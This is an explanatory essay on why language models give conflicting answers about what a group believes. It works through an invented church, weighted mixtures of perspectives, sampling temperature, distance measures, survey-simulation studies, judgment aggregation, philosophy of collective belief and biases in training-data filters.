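# Why language models give incompatible answers about what a group of people believes

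## How a language model answers a question about what a group believes

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict how a passage continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them what other people think, such as whether Catholics accept the death penalty, how much young Americans trust vaccines, or what Mongolians want from their government. Some researchers now put survey questions to language models instead of to people. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) mentions uses such as testing a questionnaire before the real survey and simulating human behaviour in artificial societies.

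A language model may give incompatible answers about what a group believes, and researchers disagree about why. Some attribute this to real disagreement among the group's members, some to how much outsiders have written about the group, and some to how the question is worded. Others think a model may have learned how opinion in the group is divided but still fail to reproduce that division when it has to pick an answer.

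An invented case makes the problem easier to see. Suppose that a church, the Orrin Fellowship, has 10,000 adult members, and that its governing council teaches that nobody should trade on the weekly day of rest. The town where most members live proposes to let shops open that day. A perfect survey would find 6,000 members in favour of the proposal and 4,000 against. Someone who has no such survey asks a language model what the Orrin Fellowship believes about shops opening on the day of rest. (Assume that people have written as much about the Fellowship as they would about a real church of its size.)

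### Four kinds of conflict

In the simplest case, a user sends the same question twice and gets conflicting answers. The first answer is that Orrin members support the proposal, and the second is that they oppose it. The answers differ because the program that runs the model picks its words partly at random.

A change of wording can have the same effect. The model answers yes when asked whether Orrin members think shops should be free to open on the day of rest, and also when asked whether they think the day should stay free of trade. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, but the two are incompatible.

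Sometimes a single reply includes both views, saying that some members of the Fellowship believe shops may open and others believe they must not. Such a reply can be true, because members can disagree. It becomes a contradiction when it attributes both views to the Fellowship as a whole, or opens with "no" and then argues for yes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its hidden reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then reversed itself a line later. The paper attributes this to a strong bias towards "no" on simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Because a model can contradict itself even on a question that people don't disagree about, a self-contradictory reply is weak evidence that the people it describes disagree.

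The last kind of conflict is between the answer a model chooses and the percentages it writes down. A model that has to pick one answer as an Orrin member might pick "support" every time, but might write 60% and 40% when asked how the members divide. A model's *sampled distribution* is how often it gives each answer when it has to choose one. Researchers measure this by sampling its answer repeatedly or by reading its probabilities for the answer options. Its *stated distribution* is the set of percentages it writes.

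Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to output A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It returned A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70% and 30%. The prompt contained the correct proportions, so ignorance of a group's opinions cannot explain why the sampled answers didn't match them.

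Liu and colleagues compared the two distributions on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, and found that the most likely answer differed on 37% of questions, averaged over three models. Some of these differences may come from near-ties, because the stated distributions were flat and a shift of a few percentage points could change which option came first.

### What "believes" can mean

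Some apparent contradictions come from the question itself. "What does the Orrin Fellowship believe?" has at least four readings:

- the majority view, which is support for the proposal;
- the division of opinion, which is 60% to 40%;
- the official doctrine, which is the council's teaching against trade;
- the view of a typical member.

The replies "the Fellowship opposes Sunday-style trading" and "Orrin members support Sunday-style trading" can therefore both be correct, because the first describes the council's position and the second describes the majority's. Neither reply helps a shopkeeper estimate how many customers to expect.

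The typical member is the hardest of these to define. Suppose the Fellowship splits 60 to 40 on three unrelated questions. Only about 22% of members (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) hold the majority view on all three, so a person who is typical in every respect is in a fairly small minority. A model told to answer as a typical member also has some reason to return "support" on every run. That would be a fair answer to the instruction, but it would leave out the views of 4,000 people.

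Researchers mix these readings in their prompts. Liu and colleagues instruct a model to respond as a typical member of a group, then compare its probabilities with the full distribution of the group's answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, use the instruction "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats", which doesn't specify whether one Democrat or all of them should answer. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, asks for one specific person's answer, based on what is typical and plausible for someone with that person's characteristics.

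Doudkin, who works at the company Minds AI Labs, used one survey question to test whether the word "typical" is what makes simulated respondents so alike. Dropping the clause containing that word did not change the number of answer options that no simulated respondent chose, and neither did asking for one randomly drawn person. The instruction to be typical therefore does not explain the missing answers on that question, although it is still a poor way to ask for a division of opinion.

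### From a collection of text to a probability

A language model learns from its *training corpus*, a body of text taken mostly from the web. Software first splits this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. During training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the result is a function that takes any stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token.

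To produce text from this function, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities (*sampling*), appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. Given the opening of a letter by a lifelong Orrin member, it continues the letter. Developers turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, in which they supply conversations between a user and an assistant and adjust the model until the assistant's turns suit them. Jang and colleagues found that post-training also narrows the spread of a model's answers.

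Language models are trained on text by people who disagree. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a toy experiment to show how this affects a model. The training data is an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each a list of ten propositions, and trained a small neural network to predict them.

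The network then produced articles that contradicted one another, as the originals had. Most were individually consistent, with 31% fitting the first kind of author and 33% the second. The remaining 36% fitted only the kind that believes everything. Andreas could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy, although the training data did not label it. Setting that internal state to the average for the first kind of author made the network write that author's propositions 89% of the time.

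Andreas concludes that we have no reason to expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to hold, as a whole, a belief about any given proposition. Beliefs belong to the authors it imitates. Real corpora are messier than lists of propositions, and Andreas grants that real models infer their authors much less cleanly than this network did.

### Perspectives

The encyclopedia has a general form. Call the point of view from which a passage is written its *perspective*, and write z for it. The probability of an answer is then

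P(answer | prompt) = Σ_z P(z | prompt) × P(answer | z, prompt)

The probability that a model gives an answer is the average of that answer's probability from each perspective, weighted by the probability that the prompt calls for that perspective. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula, with hidden "concepts" in place of perspectives, to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model continues "Marie Curie was" with her nationality and not her profession, because the examples make a document that lists nationalities far more likely than other kinds. *PICLe* (2024) uses the same formula with personas as the hidden variable. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) describes the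 idea in words, with the model as a superposition of perspectives and the prompt inducing one of them.

Suppose the model can answer the Orrin question from the perspective of a reform-minded member or a traditional one, and the prompt makes the two equally likely. The reform-minded member answers "support" with probability 0.9 and the traditional member with probability 0.3. The model then answers "support" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

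If the question is reworded to mention the council's teaching, the weights might shift to 0.2 for the reformer and 0.8 for the traditionalist. The total then falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and "oppose" becomes the more likely answer, even though the answers from each perspective stay the same.

The formula holds for any hidden variable z, so the dispute is mainly over what z is in practice. If z ranges over members of the group, conflicting answers reflect a real division among them, but if it ranges over journalists, critics and novelists who wrote about the group, the conflict reflects what outsiders have written. Or z may depend mostly on how the question is phrased and hardly at all on which group it names. Another objection is that the left-hand side of the formula, the probability of each answer when the model must choose, doesn't show what the model has learned about the group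 at all.

Counting answers can't show which of these positions is right, because a total of 0.60 could come from the reformer and the traditionalist above, from a single undecided member, or from two newspapers with opposite editorial lines. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the wording, the named group or the way of asking, and see which part of the sum changes.

### The arithmetic of a draw

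Suppose the model answers "support" with probability 0.6 and "oppose" with probability 0.4. A user who asks twice, independently, should expect contradictory answers almost half the time, since the probability of getting one of each is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The probability that ten independent answers all agree is 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Most systems let the developer change the probabilities before the draw with a setting called *temperature*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the program squares them, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69% and 31%.

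| Temperature | Support | Oppose | Two draws conflict | Ten draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 49% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 48% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 43% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 21% | 29% |
| towards 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the program always picks the most likely answer, so its answers no longer contradict each other. But a user who repeated the question would get the same answer every time, that Orrin members support the proposal, and could not learn that 40% of them do not.

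Current models can repeat the same answer far more often than a 60/40 split would produce. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Each model predicted each person's answers to two questions about vaccines ten times, at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. According to the table, a 60/40 split at that temperature would give ten matching answers only 29% of the time, so the two steadier models must have put nearly all the probability on one option for most of these profiles.

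These predictions were steady but inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions put the share of respondents who disagreed that vaccines are safe at 34%, but the actual share was 4%.

There is no natural temperature setting for questions about opinion. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that several survey questions produced only a single answer at low temperatures, while higher temperatures raised the risk of erratic replies. Its tests used 0.9 as a compromise. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), lowering the temperature worsened the match with human survey answers for every prompt style tested.

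The temperature setting also doesn't always take effect. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tested 105 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and a temperature of 0 had no effect on 47 of them. Even when a provider applies the setting, a response at temperature 0 may not repeat exactly, according to *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026). A claim that a model "always" gives a certain answer about a group is therefore hard to judge without knowing the temperature and the number of runs.

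### An answer need not exist before the draw

A model that answers "support" may not have had that answer ready before it replied. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to show why. In the game, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player picks the object at the start and sticks to it. A model in the same role gives answers that fit its earlier ones without committing to an object, then names one at the end that fits them all. If the user regenerates the final reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

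Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, built a short version of the game for physics students. The instructions told Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was thinking of an object, but did not specify one. After answering that the object was man-made, the model was asked 16 times, from that same point in the game, whether the object was relatively small. It answered yes 14 times and no twice. One "yes" led to a lamp, and a "no" led, after further questions, to a car.

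Shanahan and colleagues similarly describe a chat assistant as playing a role that the conversation so far leaves partly open. At any point many characters fit the text, some better than others, and each new token rules some of them out. This spread of characters corresponds to P(z | prompt) in the formula. They mean this as a description of behaviour and take no position on whether the characters exist separately inside the network.

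On the Orrin question, then, a model told to speak as a member may not settle on that member's view until it generates the word "support" or "oppose". The rest of the reply has to fit that word. If the model happens to generate "support", it goes on to give a supporter's reasons, perhaps with a remark about families who work six days a week. The reply reads like a considered position with an argument behind it, but the model picked the position by chance, before it produced any of the reasons.

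This has limits. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could write the object down in a monologue hidden from the user and then keep to it. Many current assistants write hidden reasoning before they reply. They therefore commit earlier, but the reasoning is also sampled text, so they can commit to something else in a fresh run.

How much a model's answers vary also depends on how tightly the question constrains them. Students asked Tufino why a model that works by chance keeps getting textbook physics problems right. Tufino replied that physical law and logic leave very few plausible continuations, so nearly all the probability falls on one of them. "What is the capital of France?" also leaves very few plausible answers, while "What does an Orrin member think?" leaves many.

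### How far apart two distributions are

Comparing a model's answers with a survey, or its sampled distribution with its stated one, requires a measure of distance. The commonest in this field is the *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. For distributions p and q over the same options it is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

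*Beyond Facts* (2026) describes the distance between two distributions of answers as the minimum amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common.

The Orrin members split 60/40. A model that always answers "support" has the distribution 100/0, and its distance from the members is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, so 40 of every 100 answers would have to change to match the members' split. A model that writes down 70/30 is at a distance of 0.1, the same as a coin toss (50/50).

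The model that always names the majority view is thus four times as far from the division of opinion as a coin flip, which carries no information about the Fellowship. Meister and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Across three collections of survey questions, a rule that put all the probability on each group's most common answer had a distance of about 0.71, compared with 0.36 for a rule that spread it evenly over the options. Two distributions can also be close together but have different majorities, as with 51/49 and 49/51, which are only 0.02 apart.

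Small samples increase the measured distance. When Meister and colleagues drew 30 answers at random from the true survey distributions, the draws were still 0.115 away from those distributions on average, so even a perfect model would usually not score near zero when judged on 30 draws.

Total variation distance also ignores the order of the options. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", moving an answer one step adds as much to the distance as moving it four. For ordered scales, Huang and Lee use the Wasserstein distance, as do Liu and colleagues in part of their work. This measure also counts how many steps each answer is moved.

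## First view: the conflicting answers reflect real disagreement within the group

If a pollster asks two randomly chosen Orrin members whether shops should open on the day of rest, they will often give opposite answers, because the members are split 60 to 40. This is not a fault in the poll. A model whose probabilities for "support" and "oppose" match that split will give conflicting answers just as often when asked twice. On the first view of why models give conflicting answers, this model is working properly, because its answers reflect real disagreement among the members.

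On this view, each z in the formula for perspectives stands for a member, or a set of members who think alike. P(z | prompt) should equal that set's share of the Fellowship, and P(answer | z, prompt) should equal the rate at which its members give the answer. If a model gets both right, asking it repeatedly amounts to polling the Fellowship. Catholics and young Americans, like the Orrin members, disagree among themselves on most questions worth asking, so a single consensus answer will usually be false of many of them.

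Training gives some reason to expect answers that vary in this way. A model predicts text best when the probability it gives each continuation equals the frequency of that continuation in similar passages. If all Orrin members wrote equally often and 60% of their letters backed the proposal, training would push the probability of "support" in such a letter towards 0.6. Andreas's network, trained on an encyclopedia whose authors contradicted one another, reproduced their disagreements while keeping most articles consistent. But some members write more than others, so a member who sends the local paper ten letters has ten times the weight of a member who sends one, and members who never write are left out.

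### GPT-3 and the American voter

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the vocabulary for this view and ran the first large test of it. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, before chat assistants became common, so their results may not carry over to models whose answers post-training has made less varied.

Most discussion at the time treated bias as a single property of a model. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model contains many biases, for and against the same groups, and that the prompt selects among them. They coined the term *algorithmic fidelity* for how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human subgroups. They proposed four criteria for it:

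- *Social science Turing test*: people can't tell the model's responses from human ones.
- *Backward continuity*: a reader can infer from a response the main traits of the person that the prompt described.
- *Forward continuity*: the response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- *Pattern correspondence*: ideas, demographics and behaviour go together in the responses as they do in human data.

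They set no numerical thresholds and asked instead for repeated support across different data sources, measures and groups.

Argyle and colleagues wrote a *backstory* for every participant in a real survey, a short first-person text based on that person's answers. One reads in part: "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." Each text stopped mid-sentence, and GPT-3 completed it. They called the set of simulated people, one for each human participant, a *silicon sample*.

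The backstories also solved a statistical problem. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. The overall vote is then

P(V) = Σ_B P(V | B) × P(B)

GPT-3's own P(B) reflects the people who write on the internet, who don't represent voters as a whole. Argyle and colleagues therefore took P(B) from the survey and used GPT-3 only for P(V | B), so their results can support only the part of the first view about how a given kind of person answers. A user who simply asks what Americans think relies on the model's own mix of perspectives, which Argyle and colleagues expected to be skewed.

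Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 repeat a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe each party's supporters. They then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists from both sources, without telling them which ones GPT-3 had written. The judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists were written by humans. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 60.1% of the human lists, and the supposed writer's party for 52.8% of GPT-3's. Random guessing would score 33%.

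The best-known experiment used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The backstories gave up to ten traits, including race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance, and ended with words such as "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers then recorded the probability GPT-3 gave to each of the two candidates' names. In the table, agreement is the share of respondents who reported voting for the candidate to whom GPT-3 gave the higher probability.

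| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican vote, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Republican vote, survey | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Agreement, all respondents | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Agreement, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Agreement, weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Agreement, independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have copied the 2020 votes from reports of the result. But the figures somewhat overstate its ability, because each backstory included the person's party and ideology, which are enough to predict most American votes. Among independents, whose party label doesn't help, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that independents are hard for anyone to predict, since they are the most torn between the candidates and the least interested in politics. That is a fair defence of GPT-3, but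 the evidence for the first view is still weakest among independents.

For the agreement scores, every probability above one half also counted as a Republican vote and every other probability as a Democratic one, so two people with identical backstories always received the same vote. The votes varied only because the backstories differed, whereas an ordinary user gets conflicting answers by running the same prompt repeatedly.

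In a further experiment, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 survey and had it predict the twelfth. They then measured the association between each pair of answers with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The values for GPT-3 differed from the human values by only −0.026 on average, and most pairs that were strongly associated in the human data were also strongly associated in the GPT-3 data. A model that had learned only the overall percentages could not have produced this result. But GPT-3 had eleven real answers to work from each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same associations would appear if it generated all twelve.

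Later evidence is less favourable. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed results, and *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from GPT-5.4 still differ meaningfully from human samples.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Even a model with perfect data about a group could give answers that can't all be true. Suppose the Orrin Fellowship is considering whether to build a school, and its members form three equal blocs. The Builders think the Fellowship has money to spare and should spend it on a school. The Savers agree about the money but don't think having it is a reason to build. The Doubters would build if there were money to spare, but they think there is none, so they oppose the school.

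| | There is money to spare | If there is money to spare, we should build | We should build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | yes | yes | yes |
| Savers | yes | no | no |
| Doubters | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent, yet two thirds of the members say there is money to spare, two thirds say they should build if there is, and two thirds say they should not build. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) gives the same pattern with a government deciding on a budget deficit and health spending. Legal scholars had already noticed a version in courts, where a majority of judges may accept each ground for finding a defendant liable while a different majority rejects liability.

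List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts every possible combination of views from members who are each consistent, gives each member equal weight, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' views on that proposition.

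A model that correctly reported the majority view on each of the three school questions would therefore appear to contradict itself. Training it to be consistent would make it misreport at least one majority. So checking a model's statements about a group for logical consistency can penalise a correct model.

This defence covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because majority views can be consistent even when members disagree. They are consistent if the members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the majority view on every proposition is then the view of the middle member. Builders, Savers and Doubters can't be ordered this way, but the members of a group that divides along a single traditional-to-reformist line might be.

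The contradiction also needs at least three connected propositions, so it can't arise from a single proposition and its opposite. If each Orrin member answers consistently, a majority can't support letting shops open on the day of rest while another majority supports keeping the day free of trade. If a model says yes to both wordings, disagreement among the members doesn't explain its answers.

### Whether a group's belief is the sum of its members' beliefs

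So far, we have judged what a group believes by counting the members who believe it. Philosophers call this the *summative* account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* attributes to Anthony Quinton. On the simplest version, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do.

Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, argued that when people talk about what a group believes, they don't ordinarily mean the sum of its members' beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a company whose dress code committee and telephone committee have the same members. All of them think spandex trousers are unsuitable for the office, and all know that the others think so. The dress code committee may well believe that spandex is unsuitable, while the telephone committee has no view. Since the members and their beliefs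 are the same in both cases, adding up the beliefs can't explain the difference. Gilbert proposed instead that a group believes something when its members have openly expressed their willingness to accept it together.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, discusses an objection to Gilbert from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In her example, all the executives of a tobacco company know that smoke contains carcinogens but agree to adopt the opposite as the company's position. On Gilbert's account, the company now believes that smoke is free of carcinogens. Yet if it announces this to the public, it seems to be lying.

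The two accounts may fit different kinds of group. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, separates *aggregate* attitudes, which summarise what individuals think, from *corporate* ones, which belong to an organisation that can act as an agent. (The third kind is *common* attitudes, which every member holds and knows the others hold.) People who share only a birth year can have aggregate attitudes without acting together, and those attitudes need not be consistent. A court or a company can also have corporate attitudes, which should be consistent.

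The first view is therefore strongest for demographic groups. Young Americans, for example, have no council to set an official position that a consensus answer could match. The Orrin Fellowship's council teaches an official position, so a model that always gives the same answer about the Fellowship's beliefs could be correct.

Even the summative reading can be misunderstood, because the speaker may not say which members count or how many of them must agree. Pettigrew imagines that 62,820,011 Russians in 1916 thought Rasputin evil and 62,820,010 thought him good, and doubts that we could then say "Russia believed Rasputin was evil". He recommends that we stop ascribing beliefs to groups in this way. A language model that followed this advice would report how opinion was divided instead of giving a single answer.

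### What makes a model's opinions more varied

If a model's answers vary because they reflect different people's perspectives, changing who is speaking should affect that variety more than changing how randomly the model picks its words. Yao (2026) tested both changes in *More Is Not More*, putting 100 open-ended questions to seven models under 19 conditions. The questions, such as why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, came from real conversations with chatbots.

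The prompts described the speaker at five levels of detail. The first was only "You are a helpful assistant", and the second gave an occupation in one sentence. The third added a name, age, race, gender and location, the fourth added education, income, religion and politics, and the fifth added a life story of about 150 words. Every level that described a person used the same 20 invented people. Another model split each reply into separate opinions, and Yao calculated the average distance in meaning between pairs of them. The table shows this distance for three of the models when each persona answered once. A higher number means more varied opinions.

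| Prompt | DeepSeek | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.598 | 0.629 | 0.535 |
| No persona, higher temperature | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.539 |
| Occupation | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.576 |
| … plus name, age, race, gender, location | 0.685 | 0.694 | 0.595 |
| … plus education, income, religion, politics | 0.676 | 0.701 | 0.597 |
| … plus life story | 0.702 | 0.722 | 0.616 |

Naming an occupation made the largest difference on all seven models. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had almost no effect, and neither did instructing the model to consider diverse perspectives. Assigning the model a personality, such as "analytical" or "warm", produced on average 37% of the gain that came from naming an occupation.

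Adding more personas widened the range of opinions more than describing each one at greater length. Yao divided the 20 fully described personas at random into groups of five and compared the groups. Depending on the model, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. The figure was about 30% when Yao randomly split the answers one model gave without personas, so chance explains only part of the difference.

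The opinions collected also depended on the procedure. Yao also interviewed each persona over three rounds with neutral follow-up questions, and had groups of five personas hold a discussion. After an allowance for chance, interviews and discussions each lacked roughly half of the kinds of opinion found in the other. Using the full life story instead of no persona raised the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 82% in interviews and 46% in single answers, but by only 15% in discussions, where the personas could read one another's replies and tended to converge.

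These results partly fit the first view, because the speaker's identity affected the answers far more than random sampling did. But on Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini, opinions became less varied when Yao added a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation. If the model were imitating individuals, details that further distinguish people should not make their opinions more alike. Yao suggests that an occupation leads the model to draw on a wide range of text, while demographic labels may trigger stereotypes. The experiment can't settle this because Yao added all the details at once.

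### Variety without accuracy

Yao calls variety necessary but not sufficient for simulating a population. The measurements record which opinions appear and how far apart they are, but not how many people hold them. A model could score well by giving opinions that are off-topic or that nobody holds.

More variety can also make a description worse. Suppose 95% of Orrin members think there should be a weekly day of rest and 5% do not. A model that answers yes and no equally often is far more varied than the members, and its total variation distance from them is 0.45. A model that always answers yes is at a distance of 0.05. On the question about shops, where members split 60 to 40, the evenly divided model is closer. A researcher can't tell which model is better without knowing how united the group is.

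A model can also produce the correct split without having learned anything about the group. For example, it might answer 60/40 about shop opening for every church in the country and be right about the Orrin Fellowship by luck.

If the first view is right, a model's answers should do more than vary. For one thing, their spread should match the spread of opinion in the group on each question. The answers should be nearly unanimous where members nearly all agree and evenly divided where members are evenly divided, and the spread should change when the prompt names a group that divides differently. With a limited number of answers the match won't be exact, but it should be about as close as it would be for a random sample of the same number of members.

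The view also predicts that a model will combine answers to related questions in the ways members do. Correct percentages on each question don't guarantee this. Suppose a model has learned the exact percentages for the three school questions, but answers each question as if it were a new, randomly chosen member. It has a 2/3 chance of giving each of these answers: that there is money to spare, that if there is, the Fellowship should build, and that the Fellowship should not build. It would then give all three in (2/3)³, or about 30%, of its simulated interviews. Together these answers are contradictory, and no Builder, Saver or Doubter holds all three. If the model answered as the same member throughout each interview, that combination would never appear, and only the majority answers would contradict each other.

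## Second view: the answers repeat what others have written about the group

Unlike the first view, the second holds that most of the perspectives in a model belong to people who have written about the group, many of whom aren't members. Newspapers report the rulings of the Orrin Fellowship's council, shop owners complain about its influence on the town, and former members publish memoirs. A model trained on all this text can give conflicting answers because the writers disagree, whatever the 10,000 members think.

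### How a group's name brings up outsiders' text

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, base this argument on the fact that web text rarely comes with a record of its author's age, race or religion. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *AboutMe*, a study of who creates websites. For example, a member of the Orrin Fellowship who writes to the local paper in favour of opening the shops may not mention her membership, because her neighbours already know about it. Nothing in her letter then connects her opinion with the words "Orrin Fellowship".

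Where those words do appear, the passage is usually about the Fellowship. Wang and colleagues argue that an outsider is at least as likely as a member to have written such a passage. A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a member of a named group. It often contains little besides the group's name, so the model continues the kind of text in which that name appears. In the formula for perspectives, z now stands for someone who writes about the group, and P(z | prompt) depends on how much each kind of writer has published.

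Suppose that members wrote 20% of the text that names the Fellowship, and that the model answers "support" with probability 0.6 from their perspective. Newspapers wrote another 50%. They mostly repeat the council's teaching, so their figure is 0.1. Campaigners for longer shopping hours wrote the remaining 30%, and since they like to quote members who agree with them, their figure is 0.9. The model answers "support" with probability

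0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.44

The model is now more likely to answer "oppose" than "support", although 60% of members support the proposal. A user who asks it twice gets conflicting answers 49% of the time, compared with 48% for a model whose answers match the members' views exactly, so the user can't distinguish the two models by how often they contradict themselves.

The two views disagree about what would change the answers. If a quarrel in the council led newspapers to publish three times as much about the Fellowship, the newspapers' share of the text would rise to 75%. A model trained on the enlarged collection would answer "support" with probability 0.27, even if no member had changed their mind.

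### Who writes the web, and what filters remove

Members can influence a model only if their writing reaches its training corpus. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that 37% of the world's people had never used the internet, and they add that cultures with oral traditions leave less text. Many people who are online have no website. Lucy and colleagues collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites and found that organisations ran roughly three quarters of the sites. The Orrin council would probably have a website, but most of its members would not.

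Developers also filter web text before training to remove pages they consider poor or harmful. Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters that select pages for quality or for English. One set of rules, written for the language model Gopher, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from legal sites. Regions differed less, with 31% of pages removed for eastern Asia and 26% for northern Europe. Some filters also discard English pages from countries where English isn't the main language, because they are designed on the assumption that each page is in a single language.

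Dodge and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a corpus that Google researchers had built from web pages, and found that its list of banned words disproportionately removed text in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans, though not all, use. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, extended the audit to 12 corpora. Using a classifier, they found the variety in 0.07% of documents in C4, and in 0.11% when they left out the list of banned words. In RedPajama, another corpus, the share was 0.007%. Of the 16 newer filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove text in this variety than text in the English associated with White Americans.

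The text that survives may not be by the people whose writing it resembles. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to judge samples from C4. The judges thought 51% of the texts in which they recognised features of the variety were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't look human-written, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media. The second view depends on this combination of scarce writing by members and common imitations. But the study measured how people write, not what they think, so it can't show that opinions are missing in the same proportion.

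Which groups lose more text depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted the people mentioned on web pages and found that two thirds were Western men. A list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. The two filters they tested that keep pages resembling a trusted source had the opposite effect. The stricter one removed 33% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 45% of those that mentioned Western men. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, most developers no longer publish their filters.

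### Comparing models with members and with outsiders

Wang and colleagues tested the argument on 3,200 people in the United States and four models. They chose 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, some of which combined race and gender. For each identity they collected 100 answers per question from members speaking for themselves, 100 from outsiders imitating a member, and 100 from each model. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, and all their answers date from July and August 2023.

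People and models wrote free-form answers in this study, whereas most earlier studies had used multiple choice. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Others asked about the political topics, such as immigration, on which opinion differed most between the identities being compared. The participants also did annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. Wang and colleagues removed explicit identity words from the answers and then measured whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or to the outsiders'. They used six measures, based on shared words, similarity of meaning, and ratings on a five-point scale.

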